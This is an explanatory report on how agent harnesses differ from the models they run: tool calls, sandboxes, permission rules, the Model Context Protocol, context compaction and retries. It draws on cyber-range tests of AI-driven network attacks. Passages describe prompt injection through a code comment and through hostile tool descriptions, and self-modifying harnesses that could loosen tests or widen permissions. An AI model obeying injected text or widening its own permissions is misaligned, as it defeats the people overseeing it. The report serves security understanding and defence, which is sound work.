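# AI models and agent harnesses: what each contributes and why the difference matters for security

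## What a model does alone and what a harness adds

A large language model (LLM) is a trained neural network that takes in text and outputs text. An AI agent, such as Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, consists of a model and the ordinary software around it, which engineers call the harness. The harness gives the model its instructions and files, runs the commands requested in the model's output, records the work and sets limits on it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) writes the relation as "agentic LLM = LLM + harness" and compares the software to the harness that puts a horse's strength to use.

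Attackers and defenders both now use agents to search source code for security flaws and to work inside computer networks. An agent's abilities depend partly on the model's training and partly on the harness, and the model and harness may come from different makers. Some models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their trained parameters and run them in their own harness. Others stay on the developer's servers, and outsiders can use them only by sending requests.

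### One question, asked twice

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a program that accepts uploaded files contains a *vulnerability*, a flaw that lets someone break a system's security. The developer pastes one source file into a request, asks "Does this program have a flaw?" and sends it to a model with no harness. The model returns a paragraph of text, which might point to a function that copies the uploaded file's name into a fixed-size block of memory without checking the name's length, so that a long name would overwrite the memory next to the block.

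That may be a correct reading of the file, but the length check may be in another file, which the request did not include and the model cannot open. The model also cannot compile the program and try a long name. According to Trivedy's *The Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a model by itself cannot keep state between interactions, execute code, obtain current information, or set up an environment to work in. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts AI models, adds that a model has no loop, so it answers one prompt and stops. If the developer then sends "Are you sure?" as a new request, the model has no record of the file or its earlier answer. Chat applications hide this by storing the earlier messages and resending them with each new one, and Trivedy counts even that as a harness.

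Now the developer puts the same question to the same model inside a fuller harness. The first output is a request to search the project for every call to the suspicious function. The harness runs the search, adds the results to the text and calls the model again. The second output is a request to read one of the files, where a caller passes on the name unchecked. The third is a request to run a short test with an overlong name. The program crashes, the harness returns the crash report, and the model's final output describes the flaw and includes the test. Security researchers call such a test a *proof of concept*, a small program or test showing that a suspected vulnerability is real. It falls short of an *exploit*, a working method of using the flaw.

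The model's parameters are the same in both cases, but in the second, its answer is based on a search of the whole project and the results of running the program.

### The loop, step by step

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's harness, runs the cycle. The harness first builds the context, the full text that goes to the model. This includes a list of tools with descriptions, standing instructions, a message about which folders and network connections commands may reach, the current working directory and, last, the user's question. Software then converts the text into *tokens*, which are numbered words or pieces of words, and the model produces new tokens in reply. Developers measure input, output and cost in tokens.

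The reply is either a message for the user, which ends the turn, or a request for an action. If it is a request, the harness carries it out, appends the request and its result to the context, and calls the model again. In outline:

```
context = instructions + tool descriptions + user's question

repeat until the time or cost limit:
    output = model(context)

    if output contains no tool call:
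        show output to the user and stop

    if the permission rules allow the call:
        result = run the call inside the sandbox
    else:
        result = "not permitted"

    context = context + output + result
```

Only the line `output = model(context)` involves the trained network. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) credits ReAct, a method Yao and colleagues presented in 2023, with formalising this cycle of reasoning, acting and observing.

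A model requests an action through a *tool call*, which is structured output that names a tool, such as a command line, and supplies its arguments, such as the command to run. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The harness can therefore check, reject or repair a proposed action before it runs, as Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*.

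The *sandbox* and the *permission rules* apply at that point. A sandbox is a technical boundary on the files, processes and networks that an agent's actions can reach. Within that boundary, a permission rule determines whether an action runs automatically, needs a person's approval or is blocked. According to Anthropic's glossary for Claude Code, each rule matches a tool's name and a pattern in its arguments, and the harness checks deny rules before ask and allow rules. For the upload program, a sandbox might block the crashing test from reaching the internet, and a permission rule might require the developer's approval before the agent changes any source file.

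The message about folders and networks that Codex places in the context is only information for the model. The software that runs the command enforces the limits. This enforcement covers less than a user might assume. Bolin notes that the sandbox applies to Codex's own command-line tool, and that tools from outside suppliers must enforce their own limits.

Codex resends the entire history with every call, so each new prompt contains the old one unchanged, with new material at the end. The total data sent grows with the square of the conversation's length, although the provider can reuse its computation for the unchanged part. Each call must also fit within the model's *context window*, the maximum number of tokens it can take into account in one call, including both input and output. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can exhaust this window, so the harness has to manage the space.

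Everything in the context reaches the model as text, whoever wrote it. A comment in the upload program might tell any reviewer to report that the code is safe, and the model may follow it as if it came from the developer. Hiding instructions in material that an agent reads is called *prompt injection*. A bare model is also vulnerable, but the worst outcome is a wrong answer, whereas in a harness the model's next output may be a tool call.

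Some jobs involve several such loops. A *sub-agent* is an agent that another agent or a controlling program starts for one part of a task. In Claude Code, a sub-agent has its own context window and permissions, and it returns a summary when it finishes. The *orchestrator* is the program or agent that hands out the parts and collects the results.

### Eight components

Researchers divide the harness in different ways. Gertler and colleagues propose eight components, and they keep a component only if it recurs across systems, corresponds to a mechanism that can fail separately, and could plausibly change capability, safety, auditability or cost. Their own illustration is an agent that does research on the web. Applied to the agent that checks the upload program, the scheme looks like this:

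| Component | What it controls | Example in the flaw-checking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestration and planning | How the agent splits a task, orders the steps and stops | List every function that handles uploads, test each suspicion, then stop |
| Context and memory | What the model receives in each call and what persists between calls | The latest crash report and a list of suspicions already ruled out |
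| Tool and action interfaces | Which actions exist and how output becomes action | Search code, read a file, compile, run a test |
| Operational knowledge | Standing instructions and procedures | "Report a flaw only with a proof of concept" |
| Sandboxing | Boundaries on files, networks, processes and the host machine | Tests run on an isolated copy with no internet connection |
| Permission model | Which actions run automatically, need approval or may not run | Reading is automatic; changing source code needs approval |
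| Verification, evaluation and observability | Checks on results, and records of the run | A separate program repeats the proof of concept and logs each command |
| Execution runtime and lifecycle management | Checkpoints, retries and time limits | The run resumes from a saved state after a failure and ends after two hours |

These are functions, and one piece of code may serve several of them. Operational knowledge is not a security control, though it can look like one. An instruction file that forbids deleting data only adds text to the context, and the model's output may not comply with it. Osmani (2026), in *Agent Harness Engineering*, contrasts such instructions with hooks, which are small scripts that the harness runs at fixed points, such as before every tool call. A hook that blocks deletion works regardless of what the model outputs.

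Guo and colleagues instead use six components: observation, context, control, action, state, and a layer for verification and governance. The last layer includes both sandbox policies and permission checks. This scheme is adequate for explaining performance, but the eight-component scheme is probably more useful for a security review, because a sandbox can work while a permission rule fails, and vice versa. The eight components come mostly from the study of coding agents, and Gertler and colleagues treat their fit to other kinds of agent as a hypothesis.

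### Harness, scaffold and evaluation harness

The terms "harness" and "scaffold" are less settled than the technology they describe. After ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, one of the Hugging Face glossary's writers publicly asked why explanations of the terms there differed. The glossary records a narrow use and a broad one. In the narrow use, the scaffold is what the model works from, such as its instructions, the tool descriptions and the expected output format, while the harness is the code that calls the model, handles its tool calls and ends the run. The instruction to report only proven flaws would then belong to the scaffold, and the code that runs the test would belong to the harness.

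In the broad use, the harness is everything except the model. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* uses the term for the whole layer that provides tools and manages context, and Trivedy writes, "If you're not the model, you're the harness." Other definitions don't fit neatly into either the broad or the narrow use. Raschka, in *Components of A Coding Agent*, defines an agent harness as the "software scaffold around an agent", which makes "harness" and "scaffold" near-synonyms and places the harness outside the agent. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) describes the harness as everything around the agent's loop, including the rules for retrying and stopping.

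Some authors reserve "scaffold" for what developers assemble before a run. Gertler and colleagues note that in practice the harness reassembles and extends that material while the agent works, which is a good reason not to insist on the distinction. A broad definition also suits security, where a tampered tool description can matter as much as a fault in the code that runs the tool. This report therefore uses "harness" to mean everything around the model.

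An older use of the word "harness" also causes confusion. An *evaluation harness* is software that gives a model or an agent a set of test tasks and scores the results. For instance, LM Evaluation Harness sends test questions to a model. The harness for SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, applies the submitted repairs and tests them. Gertler and colleagues distinguish evaluation harnesses from product harnesses such as Claude Code, which run an agent for a user, though one system can do both.

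Security tests often use both kinds of harness at once. In a *capture-the-flag task*, an agent must retrieve a hidden string from a deliberately vulnerable system. The evaluation harness starts that system and checks the string, while the agent's own harness runs the commands in between. The work is divided the same way on a *cyber range*, a simulated network where testers can try multi-step attacks. A statement that two models were tested "in the same harness" may mean only that the scoring software was the same, and the agents may have had different tools.

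### Where the boundary blurs

The line between model and harness is clear in the pseudocode but harder to draw in commercial systems. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* describes tools, such as web search, that run on Anthropic's servers, so a customer sends one request and receives an answer that already includes search results. When a customer supplies tools, the service also adds its own system prompt, which is 286 tokens long for Claude Opus 5.5 in the default setting. A request to "the model" can therefore pass through harness code that the customer did not write and does not see.

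Training also makes the model and the harness harder to separate. Anthropic publishes fixed formats for some tools, including a command line and a text editor, and trains Claude on them. Trivedy, who works for the agent-software company LangChain, reports that developers use the harness when they post-train the models behind Claude Code and Codex (train them further after the initial training on text). Useful features of the harness then shape the next model. Trivedy says this also causes overfitting, so the model performs worse when someone changes how a familiar tool works.

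Mu, Shen and Shu (2026), in *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, explain why this can happen. Let *s* be the state of a task, *c(s)* the text into which the harness turns that state, *y* a possible model output, and *d(y, s)* the action that the harness reads from that output. If *π* gives the model's probability for each output, the probability that the agent takes action *a* is

Π(*a* | *s*) = Σ *π*(*y* | *c(s)*), summed over every *y* for which *d(y, s)* = *a*.

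Both *c* and *d* belong to the harness. Fixed parameters therefore do not fix what the agent does.

Mu and colleagues tested this on Qwen3.5-2B, a small open-weight model that they had trained to complete simple tasks on web pages. They reversed the order of the fields in each page's description without changing the contents, the available actions or the rewards, so the best action at every step stayed the same. The model's most probable action changed in 52% of states, and its success rate fell from 85.0% to 19.2%. A different format change, showing the menu of actions as a list, left the success rate at 86.0%.

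Mu and colleagues also split an agent's performance into two quantities. The ceiling is the best result any model could reach under a given harness, and the mismatch is how much the current model loses by departing from the best decisions. Performance is the ceiling minus the mismatch, and it combines task success with a penalty for straying from the untrained model's habits. On this measure, the reversed fields left the ceiling at about 0.44 and raised the mismatch from 0.015 to 0.484. Training under a fixed harness changes only the mismatch, whereas a new harness can change both. In another experiment, letting the model make two clicks in one step raised the ceiling slightly but lowered the success of the already trained model. The new harness produced the better agent only after further training, so testing it with an unchanged model would have led to its rejection.

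Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, tested whether a good harness can be added after training. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, they compared a sparse harness with richer ones that list the valid tools at each step or describe every tool in detail. With one training method, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 22.5 percentage points higher when it was trained with the richest harness than when it was given that harness only for the test.

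Kim and colleagues then renamed the tools and merged thirteen of them into five, without changing what an agent could do. The model trained under the sparse harness succeeded in 2.7% of tasks, compared with 13.5% before this training. When the sparse harness was used with a second training method, 81.2% of the model's tool calls had an invalid format, and some calls were to tools that did not exist. The model trained with the same method under the richest harness formatted 95.7% of its calls correctly, and its success rate fell less steeply, from 86.9% to 69.6%.

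Both experiments used small models in simple simulated settings, and Kim and colleagues limit their conclusions to small and medium-sized open models. The public evidence on large commercial models comes mostly from practitioners' reports like Trivedy's, and it is mixed. Trivedy also notes that one Claude model scored far lower in Claude Code than in other harnesses on a test of command-line work, so a model may not perform best in the harness it was trained with.

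Functions also move between the model and the harness. Osmani describes software written to keep an earlier Claude model from ending its work too early as the context window filled. A later model largely no longer ended work early, so the software wasn't needed.

Agents can also rewrite their own harnesses. In *Self-Harness* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, an agent searches records of its own runs for recurring failures, proposes small changes to its harness, and keeps a change only after tests confirm that earlier successes still hold. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026), the agent can revise the harness's entire source code, including its instructions and tools, while the model's parameters stay frozen. A fixed layer underneath still calls the model, executes commands and records the run. It matters what such a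 layer keeps out of the agent's reach, because an agent that can add a useful tool could also loosen a test or widen a permission. Gertler and colleagues conclude that the model's name no longer identifies the system under evaluation, and that a record of the harness must accompany it.

The distinction between model and harness matters in security work because each protection is part of one or the other. A tendency to refuse certain requests, trained into the parameters, stays with the model in any harness, though it may not hold equally well in all of them. A sandbox or an approval rule protects only the runs that pass through it, so someone who downloads an open-weight model and writes a new harness runs the model without the original sandbox or approval rule.

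## How tools turn a model's text into actions

Before a model can request an action, its context has to contain a description of that action. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification of a widely used standard for connecting tools to agents, defines a tool by a unique name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema, which is a machine-readable list of the arguments and their types. Suppose the agent that checks the upload program has a tool for trying out long file names. In the standard's format, it might look like this:

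```
{
  "name": "test_upload",
  "description": "Upload a small file whose name has the given
     length to an isolated copy of the program. Returns the
     last 50 lines of the program's output.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "name_length": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 4096 }
    },
    "required": ["name_length"]
  }
}
```

The model usually doesn't have a tool's code in its context, so the wording of the tool's description matters a good deal. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 includes the description of a tool that lets the model clear its context window and start afresh. Much of that description explains that progress on the task and any saved memories survive the clearing. Without this information, a model might avoid the tool or call it at the wrong moment.

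To run the upload test, the model outputs the tool's name and a value for each argument, such as `{"name": "test_upload", "arguments": {"name_length": 300}}`. The harness parses this text as data, looks up the name and compares the arguments with the schema. A length of 300 passes, while "long" or 50,000 would fail. The harness then applies its permission rules and hands the call to the program that implements the tool, which runs the test inside the sandbox. Under the specification, that program must validate every input itself, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitise its output. The harness adds the result to the context:

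```
{
  "content": [{ "type": "text",
                "text": "Program crashed: memory error in save_upload" }],
  "isError": false
}
```

The error flag is false even though the program crashed, because the tool worked and the crash is the test result. If the tool's developer had set the flag to true, the model might have treated the crash as a broken test and moved on.

### Where calls fail

A call can fail because it is malformed, as most calls from one of Kim and colleagues' models were. The Model Context Protocol separates protocol errors, such as an unknown tool name, from tool execution errors, such as a date outside the allowed range. It recommends that the harness pass execution errors back to the model, which can often correct the argument and try again. In the specification's example, a travel tool rejects a departure date and returns the current date along with the rule that the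 departure date must be in the future. This gives the model much more information for correcting the call than "invalid input" would.

A tool's output can also mislead a model when nothing has gone wrong. In a test that Anthropic published in January 2026, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had a command shell on one machine and was tasked with breaking into a simulated network. It spent a long time looking through files on its own machine, and a command to print one of them returned nothing. The model then described a "highly restricted environment" and ended the run without ever scanning the target network. Many shell commands print nothing even when they succeed, so a harness designer might add a short note, such as "the command finished and printed no text".

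Truncated output can be hard for a model to notice. A search for every caller of a function might return 3,000 lines, but the harness might pass only 200 to the model to save space. If the harness doesn't mark the cut, the model may treat the list as complete and report that no unsafe caller exists. As one remedy, the Model Context Protocol lets a tool return a link to a file, which the harness can fetch when the model needs more.

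Results can also disappear later. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, used a harness that kept only the initial prompt and the last three responses and outputs. The model could therefore no longer see a password found four steps earlier unless it had repeated the password in its notes.

### A shell, a few functions or a toolkit

Designers can give the same model very different tools. A command shell takes one line of text and lets the model run any program on the machine. A small set of functions might let the agent only search code, read a file and run a test. A specialised toolkit accepts a high-level request and turns it into many low-level steps.

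| Interface | What the model has to supply | What the harness can check in advance | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command shell | The exact command for each program | The text of the command, whose effects may be hard to predict | Wrong syntax, or a wrong reading of raw output |
| Small set of functions | A function and a few typed arguments | Each function and argument, against a list | The task needs an action that no function offers |
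| Specialised toolkit | A goal, such as "move to this machine" | The goal and its target, though one call may start many steps | The toolkit has no method for the situation |

The best interface depends on the model. Zhang and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o four versions of their harness. In the basic version, the model wrote reflections and a plan along with each shell command. The second version accepted commands alone, the third provided a fuller terminal that kept its state, and the fourth added web search. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better with the fuller terminal and with web search than with the basic version, while GPT-4o did worse with either.

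Whether a harness runs commands at all may matter more than which interface it offers. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes capture-the-flag tasks that people had failed to solve in eight hours with chatbots from August 2025. Users with no security expertise can now solve all of them in under an hour if they can install Claude Code. The models also improved in between, so the tools don't account for all of the difference.

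### The Model Context Protocol

Without a shared format, the developer of each harness has to write a separate connector for every database, calendar or code scanner. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, replaces these connectors with one set of messages. A *server* is a program that provides tools. A *client* inside the harness requests the server's list of tools, adds their descriptions to the model's context, forwards the model's calls and returns the results. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) calls MCP the industry standard for connecting agents to applications. According to the release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026), MCP's main software kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month, though downloads are a loose measure of use.

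Since the July 2026 version, the protocol has had no session that links one call to the next. A server that needs to connect two calls returns an identifier, such as a shopping basket number, which the model has to repeat in later calls. The specification advises servers with user logins to check on every call whether the caller may use the identifier, instead of accepting the identifier as proof of permission. This is sensible because the identifier passes through the model's context, where an error or an injected instruction could replace it with another user's.

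The new version also helps organisations control tool calls. A request sent over the web now carries the tool's name in a header, so a gateway between the harness and the server can block a call without parsing its contents. A server can also interrupt a call to ask the user for confirmation. Supabase, a database company, plans to do this before running a query that would delete data.

MCP leaves most enforcement to the clients and servers that use it. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a person be able to refuse any call. Unless a client trusts a server, it must not rely on the server's annotations about how its tools behave, since a hostile server can mislabel a tool or hide instructions in its description. Even with honest servers, a harness could send a private query to the wrong company if two servers each offer a tool called `search` and the harness does not add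 a prefix to the names. MCP is also convenient for attackers, who have used it in at least one real intrusion campaign.

### Anthropic's cyber-range tests

The clearest comparison of a shell with a specialised toolkit began in 2025, when researchers from Anthropic and Carnegie Mellon University built Incalmo, a toolkit for network attacks. It translates a model's high-level instructions into the commands that carry them out. The researchers tested six models on ten simulated networks, most of them with 25 to 50 machines. One reproduced the 2017 data breach at the credit agency Equifax, and another the attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. The prompts introduced only the toolkit, the scenario and the goal, and the models worked without human help.

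With Incalmo, models fully compromised five of the ten networks and partly compromised four others. Without it, no model completed a multi-stage attack on any network, and the best result was a single stolen file. But the researchers had designed some of Incalmo's tools with these scenarios in mind, so part of the gain came from their knowledge of what the networks contained. The networks also had no active defences, and every attack relied on known vulnerabilities.

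The January 2026 test, in which Sonnet 3.5 gave up, compared three set-ups on the Equifax simulation: Sonnet 3.5 with a shell, Sonnet 3.5 with Incalmo, and the newer Sonnet 4.5 with a shell. In both shell set-ups, the machine ran Kali Linux, a free version of the Linux operating system that includes standard security-testing programs.

Using Incalmo, Sonnet 3.5 found the target machines in seconds with one scanning call. A second kind of call broke into the web server, and the toolkit chose and prepared the attack. The model then collected 48 sets of database credentials and used a short loop to copy the data from every database. Anthropic infers that Sonnet 3.5 could already plan such an attack but lacked the technical knowledge to carry it out. That seems right but incomplete, since the run with only a shell also failed because the model misjudged its situation and stopped.

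Without the toolkit, Sonnet 4.5 scanned the network in about two minutes, recognised software with a well-known flaw from 2017, wrote a working exploit from memory and reached the databases through the web server. It succeeded in two of five trials, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 85%. On five of the nine ranges in this round, it made no meaningful progress without the toolkit. In its own summary, quoted in *AIs Are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Security Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026), Anthropic accordingly reported success on "a minority of the networks". Schneier, a security expert, added that models were improving at this faster than he had expected.

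### Newer models with a plain shell

The results above are from an early stage, and Sonnet 4.5 has since had several successors. In November 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 with a code editor, a terminal and the usual Kali programs. It was the first Claude model to solve one of the company's network challenges unassisted, although Anthropic counted a challenge as solved if any of 30 attempts succeeded. By February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had solved all five network challenges in its set. That score is less informative about tools because it does not separate runs with a toolkit from runs without one.

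The best evidence on shell access comes from *Cochise* (Happe and Cito, 2026), a deliberately small harness for research on penetration testing. Penetration testing means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses. Cochise has 630 lines of code, compared with about 4,900 in the core of Incalmo. It gives the model a command line on a Kali machine already inside the target network and returns the output of its commands. The target was Game of Active Directory, a practice network of five Windows servers in three domains, which are groups of accounts and machines under common administration.

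Happe and Cito ran Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash five times each. Both models took over at least one domain in every run and all three domains in three of the five runs. Opus compromised about 38 accounts per hour, compared with 16 for Gemini, but each account cost $0.74 on average, compared with $0.11 for Gemini. The network resembles that of a badly maintained small business, and Happe and Cito conclude that such easy targets leave little room to measure further progress.

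Tests on harder ranges point in the same direction, though they isolate the effect of the tools less well. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated corporate network that requires 32 steps to take over, which would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the same model succeeded in six of ten. The later version also completed a second range, which the earlier version had failed to complete, in three of ten attempts. AISI's ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts.

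Newer models also seem to need less prompting to persist. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, describes a test on 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser. The test divides building an exploit into 16 milestones and uses the same generic harness for every model. In a single uninterrupted attempt, Mythos 5.1 reached 11.80 milestones on average. When the harness added a message to keep trying each time the model stopped early, the average rose to 12.61. In the Equifax simulation, which is a different task, Sonnet 3.5 failed the whole run because it stopped early.

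### How much of the harness's work models can absorb

Happe and Cito expect the amount of harness code needed for a given task to keep shrinking. In their field, complex early harnesses have already given way to simpler ones paired with stronger models. If a model can soon do what a harness does today, work on specialised harnesses brings only a temporary benefit.

Newer models depend less on custom toolkits such as Incalmo to exploit flaws in computer systems. Incalmo supplied knowledge of flaws and of the commands that exploit them, but Sonnet 4.5 had some of that knowledge in its parameters. Newer models have also learned to operate general tools directly from a plain Kali Linux shell. These tools include scanners and attack programs that people have refined over many years, so the models still get substantial help from existing software.

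Cochise itself gives the model more than a shell. Its planner keeps a list of tasks and gives each one in turn to a new executor, which runs the commands and reports back. In pilot runs on the same network, Happe and Cito also tried mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness without this long-term record. It made the initial break-in but did not progress to a multi-stage compromise. They caution that they tested only one pairing of model and harness, at one point in time. Still, the result suggests that models may acquire technical know-how sooner than the ability to keep track of a long attack. Smaller models are another exception, since earlier studies found that a layer of high-level actions improves their performance. Organisations that want to keep their data on their own machines often choose such models.

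The stronger reply to the absorption argument is that some of the harness's work has little to do with skill. Cochise supplies the login to a machine inside the target network, which training cannot give a model. The harness also records every prompt, command and output. A capable model could write an account of its own run, but there would be no independent check on it. Happe and Cito therefore run Cochise on a separate computer from the one where the commands execute, so the agent cannot alter its own code, settings or logs. Only the computer running Cochise needs an internet connection, to reach the model's provider, so the attacked network can stay offline.

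Happe and Cito add that a harness can block actions or require approval, and that an agent can do only what its harness offers. This second limit is weaker for Cochise than for a harness with a few fixed functions because, as they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper, an agent that can run any command has an unbounded set of actions. The harness can still log each command and hold it for approval, but a list of permitted tools restricts little when the only tool is a shell. Firmer limits then have to come from the machine's user accounts and network connections.

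## How a harness keeps a long task going

In Happe and Cito's tests, an agent whose harness kept a running list of tasks took over whole domains, while one with no long-term record got little further than the initial break-in. Long attacks and long code reviews both produce more text than a context window can hold. If the agent checking the upload program has a window of 200,000 tokens and each tool call adds 2,000, the window is full after about 100 calls, but a thorough review might need 1,000. Even a window of about a million tokens can run out, according to *Building an internal agent*, an engineer's notes on an in-house system, and the agent must then either give up or shrink its context.

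Trouble can start before the window is full. Anthropic found that models tend to lose coherence on long tasks as the context grows. Harness designers have several ways to keep the context short:

| Method | What the harness does | What the agent can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing tool results | Deletes the output of old tool calls | Details that the model never repeated |
| Compaction | Replaces the earlier conversation with a summary, usually written by the model | Anything the summary leaves out |
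| Reset with a handoff | Starts an empty context with a structured note on the current state and next steps | The reasoning behind earlier decisions |
| External notes | Stores findings in files or a database | Findings that the model never wrote down |
| Retrieval | Keeps only a file path, link or query in the context and loads the content on demand | Content that the model has no reason to look up |

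Many harnesses combine these methods. *Anthropic Context Engineering* explains that Claude Code loads a file of standing instructions at the start and searches for other files when it needs them. Searching lets the agent read the current version of a file instead of relying on an index that may be out of date. Stored notes can still become outdated, and Gertler and colleagues point out that stale material can mislead an agent even when its procedures are correct.

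### How a summary can lose a finding

Here is an invented record from the review of the upload program, followed by the summary that replaces it:

```
Call 14    clean_name() rejects names over 255 characters.
Call 15    The import page skips clean_name() for files
           that come from partner sites.
Call 16    save_upload() copies the name into a block of
           256 bytes.
```

Summary    clean_name() limits names to 255 characters, so
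           save_upload() is safe. Next: the download code.
```

The summary omits the exception found in call 15, and the flaw depends on that exception. The full record may still be on disk, but a model that reads "safe" in the summary has little reason to reopen it. Such omissions are hard to avoid because the model has to write the summary before it knows which details will matter.

These losses add up. A review of 1,000 calls that fills its context window every 100 calls needs about nine summaries. If each summary has a 90% chance of keeping a given detail, the chance that the detail remains after all nine is 0.9⁹, or about 39%.

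A harness can reduce the information lost in compaction by having the model write each finding to a file immediately, along with the line of code that supports it, and by copying that file unchanged into every new context. It can preserve the user's restrictions the same way, since compaction could also drop an early message in which the developer wrote "don't test the live server". A permission rule that blocks the live server's address would still apply even if that message were lost.

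### G-CTR: a summary built from an attack graph

A summary can also analyze what the agent has found. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) tested Generative Cut-the-Rope (G-CTR), a method that turns an agent's log into strategic advice. After every five rounds of interaction, or roughly 80 tool calls, a model reads the log and draws an *attack graph*. The points are things the agent has found, such as a server, a database or a flaw, and the arrows show which leads to which.

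The software then scores each route to a flaw:

score = *w*₁(1 − (*m* − 1)/(*M* − 1)) + *w*₂(1 − *t*/*T*) + *w*₃(1 − *c*/*C*)

Here *m*, *t* and *c* are the messages, tokens and cost between a point and the next flaw, *M*, *T* and *C* are the totals for the whole log, and the three weights add up to 1. A score near 1 means the route takes few messages and tokens and costs little. The software then treats the graph as a game in which an attacker chooses a path and a defender chooses which points to inspect. It computes the *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies where neither side can gain by changing only its own. The harness puts a short summary of the result into the agent's system prompt, which holds its standing instructions.

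The researchers ran the same model 44 times, for up to 40 minutes each, on one cyber-range challenge built around a well-known flaw from 2014. The agent succeeded in 2 of 15 runs (13.3%) without a digest, 3 of 15 (20.0%) with a digest assembled from a template by fixed rules, and 6 of 14 (42.9%) with a digest written by a model.

Success rose from 13.3% with no digest to 42.9% with the digest. If the digest had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in nine. The result is promising, but it comes from few runs on a single old flaw. The paper's abstract gives the increase as 20.0% to 42.9%, but the 20.0% came from runs with another kind of digest. *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*, a later paper from the same group (Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues, 2026), repeats the abstract's figures without the no-digest baseline.

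The digest did less for attackers when the target could change. In two easy contests, teams attacked each other while defending their own systems. A team that gave the digest only to its attacking agent lost more matches than it won against an unguided team, 43% to 33% in one contest and 24% to 19% in the other. Giving it only to the defending agent produced more wins than losses in both. With about 25 matches per pairing, these differences could be chance. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues suspect that text in the system prompt influenced the attacking agents so strongly that they responded less to new observations and kept trying routes that had stopped working.

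### Saving a run and resuming it

A *checkpoint* is a saved state from which a run can continue. For the upload review, it would include the current context or summary, the file of findings, the list of finished steps and a copy of the working files. The storage location matters because harnesses often run inside the same container (an isolated package of software and files) as the code they work on. If the container fails, the run is lost, according to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces*. Anthropic's hosted service therefore runs the harness separately from the sandbox and keeps the session in an append-only log, where software can add entries but cannot change old ones. A new copy of the harness can read the log and continue the run.

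*Long-running Agents* estimates that a developer can build a basic working long-running agent in an evening with a short script and one data file, and that most of the commercial effort goes into making such agents recoverable, secure and observable.

A crash is difficult to handle when it happens after an action but before the harness has recorded the result. Repeating a file search does no harm, but repeating a password change or a payment might. The harness can log each action before starting it and, after a crash, check whether the action took effect before trying it again.

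A checkpoint also restores only what the harness controls. In the upload review, the harness can restore an earlier copy of the program, but when an agent is working in someone else's network, the harness can't return that network to its earlier state. By the time the run resumes, an administrator may have changed a password or disconnected a machine that the notes list as available.

### Budgets and stopping rules

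A run can end when a check confirms success, when the model's output marks the work as finished, or when a budget runs out. The model's output is weak evidence that the work is finished, since models sometimes stop too early. The harness can prompt the model to continue, but it then needs some other limit, or a stuck agent could repeat the same failing command indefinitely.

Designers set that limit in turns, time, tokens or money. In a comparison by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, one harness stopped at $10 or 100 turns and another at 300 turns, and each run also had a time limit. A turn limit allows some agents more work than others, because a turn may be one short command or a long script. A time limit penalises slow models and includes the minutes spent waiting for a network scan.

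The number of model calls a token limit allows depends heavily on how the harness manages memory, because every call resends the context. With an average context of 100,000 tokens, a limit of 100 million tokens allows about 1,000 calls. If compaction halves the average context, the same limit allows about 2,000.

### The arithmetic of retries

Suppose a task has 20 steps, each of which succeeds 90% of the time. The probability that all of them succeed is

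0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12, or 12%.

Now let the harness try a step again when the first try fails. The step fails only if both tries fail, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The probability for the whole task becomes

(1 − 0.01)²⁰ = 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82, or 82%.

Retrying failed steps adds little work, since each step needs only 1.1 tries on average, but it requires checkpoints. If the agent had to restart the whole task after a failure, two tries would give it only about a 23% chance of finishing, and it would need about 13 tries to reach 82%.

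Repetition also helps with a task that usually fails. If one attempt succeeds 5% of the time, the probability of at least one success in 50 attempts is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92, or 92%.

The calculations assume that tries are independent, that a failure does no harm, and that the harness can detect whether a try succeeded. All three assumptions can be false on a live network.

Repeated attempts are not fully independent, because the same model with the same instructions tends to repeat its mistakes. Suppose one network in ten is of a kind that a model breaks into half the time, and the model never breaks into any other kind. Its average success rate is 5%, but if it makes 50 attempts on a network picked at random, the chance that at least one succeeds is only about 10%. One attempt can also make another easier. RAND observed one model using progress that a different model had left on the target,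 which saved time and money.

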